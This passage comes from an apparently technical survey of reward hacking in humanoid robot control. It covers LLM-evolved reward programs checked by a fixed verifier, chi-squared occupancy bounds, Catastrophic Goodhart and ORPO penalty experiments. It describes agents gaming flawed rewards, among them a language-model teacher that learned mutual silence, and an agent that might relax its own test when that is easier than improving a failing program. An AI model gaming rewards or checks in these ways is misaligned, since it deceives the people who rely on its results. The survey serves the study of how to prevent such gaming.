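where $h$ is the height of the box in metres, $v$ is its velocity and $v_{\text{target}}$ is its speed towards the target. The contact score $c$ is close to 1 when a hand is on the box, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the box passes 0.85 metres. Once the box is within about 20 centimetres of its target, the second stage takes over and rewards the robot for letting go and keeping still.

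Xu and colleagues keep a library of finished programs and design notes for the language model to consult. According to one note, rewarding height alone would select states in which the box is airborne, so height counts only in combination with hand contact. Notes like this let the model avoid a known loophole in later tasks. On a combined task of pushing, releasing and kicking a box, success rose from 12.5% to 21.9% with the notes alone, and to 60.9% with both programs and notes.

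In each round of the search, the language model receives the task, the best program so far and a report of where it failed, and proposes several revised programs. A numerical search called CMA-ES, which resembles the cross-entropy method, then tunes the constants in each program with 192 simulated runs. A fixed verifier checks the outcome of each run against a list of criteria, such as staying upright and leaving the box near its target. The best candidate gets another 192 runs from a wider set of starting positions, and replaces the current program only if it performs better by more than chance variation would explain.

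### Giving high-reward states more weight

To turn a stage's reward into a latent, InterEvolve averages the backward vectors of about 50,000 stored states, with weights

$$\alpha_n \propto r_n\,e^{\beta r_n}$$

When $\beta = 0$, this is the plain average. Larger values of $\beta$ give more weight to high-reward states, which helps when the wanted behaviour is rare. Xu and colleagues tested this on a task of moving a box using only the feet, because their training data contains few kicks.

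| $\beta$ | Success | States carrying 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45,000 |
| 1 | 15.6% | 28,674 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 10,655 |
| 10 | 59.4% | 2,077 |
| 30 | 28.1% | 3 |

The weights depend only on the reward, so the same formula can amplify rare exploits. At $\beta = 10$, a state with a reward of 1 has 297 times the weight of a state with a reward of 0.5, whereas in a plain average it would have twice the weight. If the store holds 5,000 states of ordinary carrying with a reward of 0.5, and 20 states in which the box has bounced into the air with a reward of 1, the bounces together outweigh all the carrying. At $\beta = 30$, the latent depends almost entirely on three states, and one simulation glitch among them could determine the robot's behaviour.

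The scale of the reward matters too. Doubling every reward has the same effect here as doubling $\beta$, whereas in a plain average, rescaling the latent would cancel the factor. According to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, reward inference in Meta Motivo uses the same weighting with $\beta = 10$, so multiplying a reward by a large number can change Meta Motivo's behaviour.

InterEvolve also recalculates the latent 50 times a second as the robot and box move. This gives the robot continual feedback about the box, but it lets the latent change much more often than in ASE, where it changes six times a second. The physical penalties and the discriminator applied only during pretraining, so the search can use sequences of latents that neither of them covered.

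### Results on eight kinds of task

The main test covers eight families of tasks, including pushing, carrying, tipping and kicking a box. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the gap between the score for doing nothing and a perfect score each program closes.

| Reward program | Success | Criteria met | Share of possible gain over doing nothing |
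|---|---|---|---|
| None (the robot stands still) | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 8.0% | 65.2% | 32% |
| Written by a person, then tuned | 18.0% | 75.2% | 51% |
| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% | 73.3% | 48% |
| Language model's first attempt, then tuned | 34.6% | 82.5% | 66% |
| InterEvolve | 86.5% | 95.6% | 91% |

The same controller executed all of these programs except standing still, so it could already produce the behaviour needed for most of the tasks. The tuned human-written rewards succeeded 96.9% of the time at pushing a box to a mark but never succeeded in five of the other task families. InterEvolve raised the success rate from 0 to 100% for carrying at chest height and from 0 to 95.3% for tipping a box onto a new face. Kicking remained the hardest, at 59.4%.

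These results also bear on how much a prior limits performance. A low score may come from a badly written reward, even when the prior permits the right behaviour. Xu and colleagues do not report how highly the failed runs scored on their own rewards, so it is unclear how many gamed those rewards and how many were ordinary failures.

InterEvolve also used more computing time, 2.1 GPU hours per task family compared with 0.6 for tuning alone, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Xu and colleagues limited the programs to a single stage and kept the search budget the same, success fell to 44.7%. Without numerical tuning, it fell to 51.6%.

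The final programs also depended on details of the large box used in the search. On three other boxes, average success fell to between 36% and 59%, and the program for pushing to a mark never succeeded. Adjusting the programs by hand brought the averages back to between 79% and 89%.

### What doing nothing scores

A robot that stands still meets almost half of the criteria without completing any task, because it stays upright, keeps the box on the floor and touches nothing it should avoid. If the reward were the share of criteria met, standing still would be a safe way to earn almost half the maximum. A motion prior would not discourage this, since people in recordings often stand still. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* describes a related problem, in which a constant bonus for staying alive leads the search to do-nothing behaviour. Its method subtracts the average reward partly for this reason.

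Partial credit can also rank programs wrongly. The tuned human-written rewards meet 75.2% of the criteria, against 73.3% for the language model's first attempt, but complete only a little over half as many tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore use full success as their main measure and also report the score for standing still.

### Turning a box by walking around it

Xu and colleagues also tested the robot on rotating a box in place, a task with no examples in the training data. A human-written reward failed. The evolved program made the robot walk around the box while pulling it, using its whole body to turn the box.

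This is new behaviour, but it isn't reward gaming, because the box ends up rotated as the user asked. It would miss the goal if the user also wanted the robot to stay in one spot, perhaps because there was no room to walk. The movement is the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether it is acceptable from how far it is from the recordings.

The prior may have allowed this strategy because a discriminator like BFM-Zero's scores one moment at a time. The recordings include both walking and pulling, and each moment of the turn may look ordinary even if the sequence is new. For the same reason, a policy can combine natural fragments into a useless tremble.

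Xu and colleagues measured how far 11 evolved skills were from 729 recordings, using only the robot's posture. Carrying at chest height and lifting a box onto a table were further from the nearest recording than 98% of the recordings were from one another, but succeeded 100% and 92.2% of the time, respectively. Pushing a box around a pillar was only at the 9th percentile for distance, but succeeded 71.9% of the time. A strict limit on distance could have blocked two of the most successful skills and kept a less reliable one.

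A separate test on following recordings gives some evidence about the search's side effects. The language model found a correction that steers the box back towards its recorded position. Success rose from 60% to 72%, and the average error at the box's surface fell from 30.8 to 24.9 centimetres. The robot still never fell. But the error in the box's orientation, which the correction did not target, rose from 23.4 to 26.2 degrees.

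### A judge the agent cannot rewrite

The language model can freely change the rewards but not the criteria for success. Xu and colleagues fix the verifier before the search begins, because the agent might otherwise find it easier to relax the test than to improve a failing program.

The motion prior provides no such protection because it restricts how the robot moves and contains no information about what the task requires. In the kicking task, for example, the robot could push the box to the mark with its hands in a way that looks natural, but this would break the criterion against touching the box with the hands. In the task of placing a box on a support, another criterion requires the hands to be clear of the box at the end, which rules out carrying the box to the mark and freezing while still holding it. These criteria serve the same purpose as ASE's rule against running into the target.

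A verifier that stays fixed during the search can still be wrong. For tasks described in words, a language model helps translate the request into criteria, and any mistake in them remains throughout the search. The agent receives the criteria and their thresholds, and the search selects the programs that best satisfy them. The 86.5% success rate was measured from new starting positions, which guards against lucky runs, but with the same criteria, so runs that exploited a loophole found during the search would still count as successes. For example, in the combined task of pushing, releasing and kicking, the box has to end within 30 centimetres of the mark, but the listed criteria do not require it to be at rest, so a box still sliding across the mark when the episode ended would count as a success.

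## A guarantee for policies that stay near reference behaviour, and its limits

InterEvolve's verifier checks each run against the task itself, but someone has to write such a check for every new task. Without one, a user needs another reason to believe that a policy with a higher score is also closer to what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a theorem that gives one, provided the policy stays close enough to some reference behaviour.

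### Rewards that are right about familiar behaviour

The theorem compares the supplied reward with a true reward, a hypothetical function that would score the intended goal exactly. Nobody can write this function down, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually imagine typical behaviour and choose a formula that captures the goal for that behaviour. They therefore assume that the two rewards have a correlation $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In states the reference policy never visits, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

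Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the supplied reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition also requires the supplied reward to correlate with the true reward, which excludes rewards that never made sense. If someone rewards a humanoid for the opposite of the goal, the result will be bad, but the humanoid hasn't exploited anything.

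Comparing a policy with the reference sets a low bar when the reference isn't attempting the task. Suppose a user wants a humanoid to run, and the people in the recordings run 10% of the time. A humanoid that runs 20% of the time and dives along the floor for the rest earns more true reward than the recordings, so it isn't hacking by this definition, although most users would say it had gamed the reward.

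The guarantee is more useful when the reference policy is better. If the reference policy's true return is already close to the best possible, the theorem can keep the new policy's return close to the best possible too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that penalising distance from a reference can work better than optimising a faulty reward alone, but that getting near-optimal results requires either a good reference or a good supplied reward. Motion capture is a weak reference in this sense because the recorded people were doing things other than the target task.

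### Deriving the bound

Let $\mu_0$ be the occupancy measure of the reference policy and $\mu_\pi$ that of the new one. The theorem measures the distance between them by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy favours states the reference rarely visits. If the reference spends 1% of its time in a state and the policy spends 10%, that state contributes 0.81. An increase of the same size from 0.01% contributes 81. Any visit to a state the reference never reaches makes the divergence infinite.

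Now standardise both rewards, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Call them $Z_{\text{sup}}$ and $Z_{\text{true}}$. The part of the supplied reward that the true reward does not explain is

$$W = Z_{\text{sup}} - r\,Z_{\text{true}}$$

Under the reference policy, $W$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Under the new policy its average may be higher, because the policy may have found states that score well for the wrong reasons. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much higher:

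$$\sum_{s,a} W(\mu_\pi - \mu_0) = \sum_{s,a} \left(\sqrt{\mu_0}\,W\right)\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}} \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

The left-hand side equals $\Delta_{\text{sup}} - r\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$, where each $\Delta$ is the new policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations. Rearranging gives the theorem:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{sup}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

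With $r = 0.6$, the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.8. If a policy gains 0.9 on the supplied reward at $\chi^2 = 1$, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.9 - 0.8)/0.6$, or about 0.17 standard deviations. If further training raises the supplied gain to 1.5 and $\chi^2$ to 4, the bound falls to $(1.5 - 1.6)/0.6$, or about −0.17. The policy now scores higher on the supplied reward, but the theorem no longer guarantees any true improvement.

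A negative bound doesn't show that the policy has gamed its reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst result that any true reward with the given correlation could produce:

$$r\,\Delta_{\text{sup}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{sup}}^2}$$

This gives 0.19 for the first policy and −0.16 for the second. Changing the minus sign between the two terms to a plus gives the best possible result, 0.89 for the first and 1.96 for the second. The second policy could therefore be slightly worse than the reference or far better, depending on the true reward, which nobody can inspect.

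The sharper formula is positive exactly when the original is, which is when $\Delta_{\text{sup}}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Since $\Delta_{\text{sup}}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a policy with $r = 0.6$ must achieve more than 80% of the largest gain possible at its distance from the reference. The threshold is 44% for $r = 0.9$ and 95% for $r = 0.3$.

### Four ways to move faster

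An invented example shows which policies the bound favours. Suppose that people in the recordings are slow or still 85% of the time, run 10%, gallop sideways 4.9% and dive 0.1%. The supplied reward is 1 for any fast movement, but the user wants only running. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.79. Each of the four policies below doubles fast movement to 30% of the time, so each gains 0.42 standard deviations on the supplied reward.

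| How the policy moves faster | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles all three fast movements | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Adds only running | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Adds only galloping | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Adds only diving | 22.5 | −3.11 | 0 |

The policy that adds only running serves the user better than the one that keeps the recorded mixture, but the theorem gives it a weaker guarantee. The bound depends on how common each movement is in the recordings, not on which movement the user wants. Diving gets the weakest guarantee because dives are so rare that a true reward with the same correlation could penalise them severely.

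Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the return on the supplied reward, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the supplied reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The bound is zero for the reference policy itself, so a designer who knows $r$ can always avoid hacking. But Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which the bound never rises above zero even though a better policy exists, so a designer who follows the bound strictly has to give up the improvement.

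### Why visited states matter more than single actions

A designer could instead penalise the policy when its choice of action differs from the reference policy's. Language-model training usually does this by penalising changes in the probability of each word. In text generation, only one sequence of words leads to any given partial text, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence over word choices then equals the divergence over visited states, up to a constant factor. A humanoid can reach the same pose by many routes, so the two divergences are not equivalent there.

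They also prove that a very broad class of penalties on action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement. Their counterexample can be adapted to a humanoid that cannot get up once it has fallen. Suppose it starts upright 99% of the time. At each upright step, the reference policy has a 2% chance of taking an action that makes it fall, and a new policy raises this to 4%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.008, but with $\gamma = 0.98$, the discounted share of time on the floor rises from 50% to 67%. If the supplied reward mistakenly favours lying down but otherwise matches the true reward, this small change in actions raises the supplied reward and lowers the true one.

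This favours the discriminator in FB-CPR, Meta Motivo's training method, because it compares visited states. Tirinzoni and colleagues tried behaviour cloning as an alternative, which compares single actions, and it earned lower returns, but nobody checked either version for gaming. Like behaviour cloning, the barrier on the tennis robot's latents treats each choice separately, so a long series of permitted deviations could still take the robot into states the players never reached.

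Laidlaw and colleagues show that the same bound holds for state occupancy alone when the rewards depend only on states, so the recordings need not include actions.

### What carries over to Meta Motivo

FB-CPR penalises a KL divergence over pairs of states and latents, but a small KL divergence does not imply a small $\chi^2$. If a policy raises a state's share from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.08 but $\chi^2$ is about 100. With $r = 0.6$, the bound would then subtract 8 standard deviations from the supplied gain before dividing by $r$. The discriminator's reward also penalises such increases weakly. When the policy visits a state 100 times as often as it appears in the data, the log-ratio penalty is 4.6, whereas a $\chi^2$ penalty grows in proportion to the ratio.

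FB-CPR's divergence is also an average over all the latents in training, while a user runs one latent at a time. A latent that accounts for a thousandth of training could have a divergence of 50 and add only 0.05 to the average. The unusual rewards for which a guarantee matters most may lead to such rare latents.

Motion capture doesn't come from a single policy, either. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that the recordings may contain noise and artefacts and that, in general, no purposeful or stationary policy generated them. The derivation still holds, because it works for any distribution of states, including the frames of a dataset. But the user loses the fallback, because there may be no policy with which the simulated humanoid could reproduce those frames exactly. A finite set of frames also covers almost none of a continuous space, so the exact $\chi^2$ would be infinite for practically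 any policy. It becomes meaningful only if someone defines how close a state must be to a recorded one to count as familiar. In FB-CPR, the discriminator determines this implicitly.

The discriminator can estimate the occupancy ratio badly. Laidlaw and colleagues also use one, and Liu and colleagues found that it received too few updates to be accurate. The resulting policies still visited states that the reference never reached, although training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits in some tests. Liu and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Rare states are the hardest to estimate and contribute the most to $\chi^2$. For stability, Laidlaw and colleagues discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating $\chi^2$,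 which could hide a rare exploit.

The last quantity a user needs is the correlation $r$, which they could estimate by scoring a sample of recorded clips by hand and comparing those scores with the supplied reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that $r$ is at least 0.8 if the average squared error is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $r$ without such scores. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across their five tasks.

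Even a user who knew $r$ could not apply the theorem to Meta Motivo. The theorem requires a penalty of $0.44\sigma$ when $r = 0.9$ and $0.95\sigma$ when $r = 0.3$, but Meta Motivo's prior has the same strength however carefully the reward was designed.

### When rare errors are enormous

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely. The paper models the supplied reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the chance that it exceeds a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. In that case, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high supplied reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, with no more true reward than the reference policy earns.

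It does so by making an enormous error slightly more likely. Suppose the policy raises the chance of an error above $t$ to $10/t$, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The cost depends on how rare such errors were:

| $t$ | New chance | KL if the old chance was $e^{-t}$ | KL if the old chance was $1/t^3$ | $\chi^2$ if the old chance was $1/t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 | 10,000 |
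| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.002 | 10,000,000 |

When the reward error has heavy tails, a policy can aim for rarer and larger errors and get the same gain with a KL divergence that falls towards zero. Exponential tails do not allow this. Kwa and colleagues say that the weakness remains when the penalty applies to visited states, so FB-CPR does not avoid it by penalising states instead of actions.

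One possible reply is that the $\chi^2$ penalty grows as the trick becomes more extreme, as the last column shows. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues also holds for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$. With a fixed limit on such a divergence, the expected reward stays finite for a class of heavy tails on which KL fails. That class does not include tails as heavy as $1/t^3$.

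A simpler remedy is to bound the reward. All of Meta Motivo's test rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no single error can be enormous. An unbounded reward for speed would be riskier, particularly in a simulator where a body that starts slightly inside the floor can fly off the ground. But bounding causes problems when extreme values matter. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

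Their theorem also shows only that these bad policies exist, and ordinary training may never find them. They tested two reward models for language and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit.

For a humanoid, the doubtful assumption is that the error is independent of the true reward. Errors in a speed reward occur in particular movements, such as dives, that the user doesn't want. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but occur only when the true reward is mediocre. Selecting for a very high sum of true reward and error then selects mediocre results with large errors, so the true reward ends up no better than average.

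### When the prior isn't sure what people would do

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, which holds even if the penalty works perfectly. The penalty keeps a policy close to a learned model of trusted behaviour, but that model is only an approximation. Suppose people never perform some action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1% because the data cannot rule it out. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people's behaviour.

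A careful imitator must assign some probability to reward-maximising behaviour in situations that its data doesn't cover. Suppose it considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis that fits the data, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the reward. Past observations can't distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the longer hypothesis about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent that maximises the reward in this way after the event therefore incurs a KL divergence of at most about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it continues.

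More data helps very little, because it makes the simplest event yet to occur only slightly harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for an episode of 256 tokens. With the larger budget, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a safe way to earn reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, after which the base model also assigned high probability to further silence. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

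A KL budget of 10 lets a policy commit to a behaviour that the model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment does not confirm their whole theory, which also assumes that the highest-scoring policies are simple to describe. Their proof uses an ideal imitator that is impossible to build.

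The objection probably applies more directly to PULSE's prior than to Meta Motivo's discriminator. PULSE's prior predicts the next latent from the current state, so once a humanoid is standing still, the prior will probably assign high probability to continuing to stand still. A penalty on occupancy also depends on how much time the policy spends in each state overall. If people in the data stand still 10% of the time and a policy does so all the time, its KL divergence from the data is 2.3 nats, even if each moment looks natural. The discriminator still has to extrapolate to states and latents that the recordings do not cover, and a policy can exploit scores that are too high there.

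Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the remedy. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0 to an action, the imitator uses 0. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time. As long as one of the retained models is correct, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the real demonstrator.

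This imitator also takes too much computing power to calculate exactly. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but if a mistake could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues would first want strong grounds for believing that the ensemble includes every important possibility. A humanoid robot in mid-stride also can't stop and wait for an answer, so it would need a safe movement to fall back on. A sufficiently pessimistic prior would also block useful inventions, such as InterEvolve's robot turning a box by walking around it.

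## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

To test whether a penalty prevents gaming, researchers need tasks where they know both the true reward and the flawed one. Laidlaw and colleagues put together five such tasks. They trained policies on the flawed reward and scored them on the true one, which none of the humanoid studies did.

### Five tasks with a known true reward

| Task | Supplied reward | True reward | Reference policy | Gaming without a penalty |
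|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: steer a few automated cars at a highway on-ramp | High average speed | Short average commute | Imitates a standard model of human driving | A car stops on the on-ramp for good |
| Pandemic: set the level of lockdown | Ignores political cost | Includes political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | Decisions with a high political cost |
| Glucose: give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk | Imitates an established insulin controller | Very poor health scores |
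| Tomatoes: water plants on a grid | Tomatoes that look wet | Tomatoes that are wet | Learned from the true reward, plus 10% random actions | Stands in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks wet |
| Language model: answer requests | Score from a small model | Score from a model over 100 times larger | Fine-tuned on example answers | Nonsensical text |

The traffic exploit works because cars on the highway no longer have to slow down for merging traffic. This raises the average speed, even though the cars on the on-ramp wait forever.

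Each supplied reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy. The team tuned the training so that policies trained without a penalty would optimise the supplied reward thoroughly and game it. In the language task, even the larger model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and policies gamed it too with enough optimisation.

### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

The theorem's penalty depends on how often the new policy visits each state-action pair compared with the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this ratio with a discriminator, as in FB-CPR. Their algorithm is called ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation). In each round, it collects runs from both policies and trains the discriminator $d(s,a)$ to minimise

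$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-d(s,a)}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\log\left(1+e^{d(s,a)}\right)\right]$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the new policy's occupancy measure and $\mu_0$ the reference's. The best possible discriminator outputs $d = \log(\mu_\pi/\mu_0)$, so $e^d$ is the ratio. Averaging $e^d - 1$ over the new policy's own steps gives an estimate of $\chi^2$. PPO then updates the policy with the reward

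$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)}$$

and the next round begins. The new policy therefore loses reward wherever it goes much more often than the reference does. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, it starts as a copy of the reference. The exponential can become enormous, so ORPO limits the size of the penalty on each step. Training crashed without a limit, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

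The KL divergence version subtracts $\lambda d$ instead. FB-CPR's penalty has the same form, except that its discriminator compares state-latent pairs. Of the tested penalties, the KL penalty on states is therefore the closest to Meta Motivo's prior.

### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The table shows the median true return across five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. The results for each kind of penalty are for the strength that gave the best true return.

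| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
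| State-action pairs, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| *Trained on the true reward* | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Every penalty prevented the worst gaming, but the action penalties did not meaningfully improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The KL version's lead of 0.06 in the pandemic task is no larger than the spread between runs. The glucose task shows why. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the shortfall adds up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. An action penalty strong enough to prevent this leaves the policy little room to improve on the reference.

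The χ² penalty on state-action pairs closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in both the traffic and glucose tasks. In the pandemic task it closed only 11%, and the best penalty closed 21%. The reward supplied in the pandemic task omits political cost, so staying near the reference can limit that cost, but the policy isn't rewarded for reducing it.

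In the tomato task, the penalised policy scored higher than the one trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward evidently doesn't always find the best policy, so the last row is not a strict upper limit.

The χ² penalty beat KL on every task when both were applied to state-action pairs. When they were applied to states alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic tasks. But its traffic result was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs, so at least one run must still have gamed the reward. KL was also unreliable with the language model. When another language model compared the answers with the reference's, the median KL run won 51.5% of comparisons and the median χ² run won 52.8%, but one KL run won only 12%.

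### Too little penalty and too much

The next table gives results for the χ² penalty on state-action pairs at every strength tested. The unit $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the supplied reward under the reference policy.

| Strength | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.02σ | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05σ | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
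| 0.1σ | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.2σ | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5σ | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1σ | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| *Reference policy* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

In the pandemic task, 0.02σ worked best and 0.2σ removed nearly all of the gain. In the traffic and tomato tasks, 0.02σ was far too weak and 0.2σ worked best. The change from gaming to good behaviour can be abrupt. At 0.1σ, the median traffic run did well, but the standard deviation of 30 shows at least one run failed badly.

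The strongest penalty made the glucose policy worse than the reference. An exact penalty of that strength should have kept the policy near the reference, so the cause was probably error in the discriminator's estimate of the penalty. A stronger penalty magnifies these errors, which can then outweigh the reward.

The best strengths are weaker than those the theorem usually gives. Its formula, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, gives 0.2σ only when the correlation $r$ is about 0.98. A designer who followed the theorem with $r = 0.6$ would use 0.8σ and lose part of the available gain in the traffic and tomato tasks.

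Liu and colleagues point out that ORPO's designers used the true return to choose the penalty's strength, which a real user can't do. ORPO's results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve. Liu and colleagues instead trained the policy against the worst true reward that a given correlation with the proxy allows. They scored the trained policies on 1,000 other possible true rewards at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, their general method had a higher average score than ORPO over a wide range of correlations, and its scores varied less.

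In some tasks, no penalty strength $\lambda$ would work even if the user could see the true return. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this by comparing three policies: a safe reference, one that games the reward and one that does what the designer wants. If, for example, the wanted policy gains 2 on the supplied reward at a divergence of 4 from the reference, it beats the reference only if $\lambda < 2/4 = 0.5$. If the gaming policy gains 10 at a divergence of 6, the wanted policy beats it only if $\lambda > (10-2)/(6-4) = 4$. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions. If the gaming policy's divergence were 30, any $\lambda$ between 0.31 and 0.5 would work.

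Opryshko and colleagues made this comparison in four gridworlds, with ten training runs in each. When the policies chose their actions partly at random, with better actions more likely, a suitable $\lambda$ existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three. When the policies nearly always chose their best action, a suitable $\lambda$ existed in 0 to 60% of runs, depending on the gridworld and the divergence. They ranked only three fixed policies, so training with a penalty might still find a fourth that improves on the reference.

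One of the four gridworlds was another version of the tomato task, where a suitable $\lambda$ existed in at most 30% of runs. ORPO succeeded on its own version, perhaps because its reference policy had learned from the true reward and only its random actions had to be removed. The reference policy in the later test had learned in a world without the exploit, and what it learned transferred imperfectly.

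### Good behaviour from useless rewards

In an older set of experiments, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards with no useful information. The agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* learned only from stored experience, which included actions and rewards, and never tried anything out during training. The researchers replaced every stored reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

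In one task, a simulated one-legged body called the hopper should move forwards quickly without falling. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. The table shows the average episode length for the hopper and a two-legged walker, using data from moderately skilled policies. ATAC and CQL are two offline learning algorithms.

| Body and algorithm | Stored episodes | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
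|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 457 | 504 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker, ATAC | 840 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 840 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

The negated reward penalises the hopper for staying up and moving forwards, but the hopper trained with ATAC stayed up for almost the whole episode and generally moved forwards well. On some datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards outscored agents trained with the true one.

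CQL did badly on the walker with every reward, including the true one. For all of these runs, Li and colleagues had deleted the steps in which the body falls. When they left those steps in, CQL kept the walker up for 991 steps with the true reward. Its failures in the table are therefore weak evidence about the effect of wrong rewards.

### Why pessimism can replace a reward

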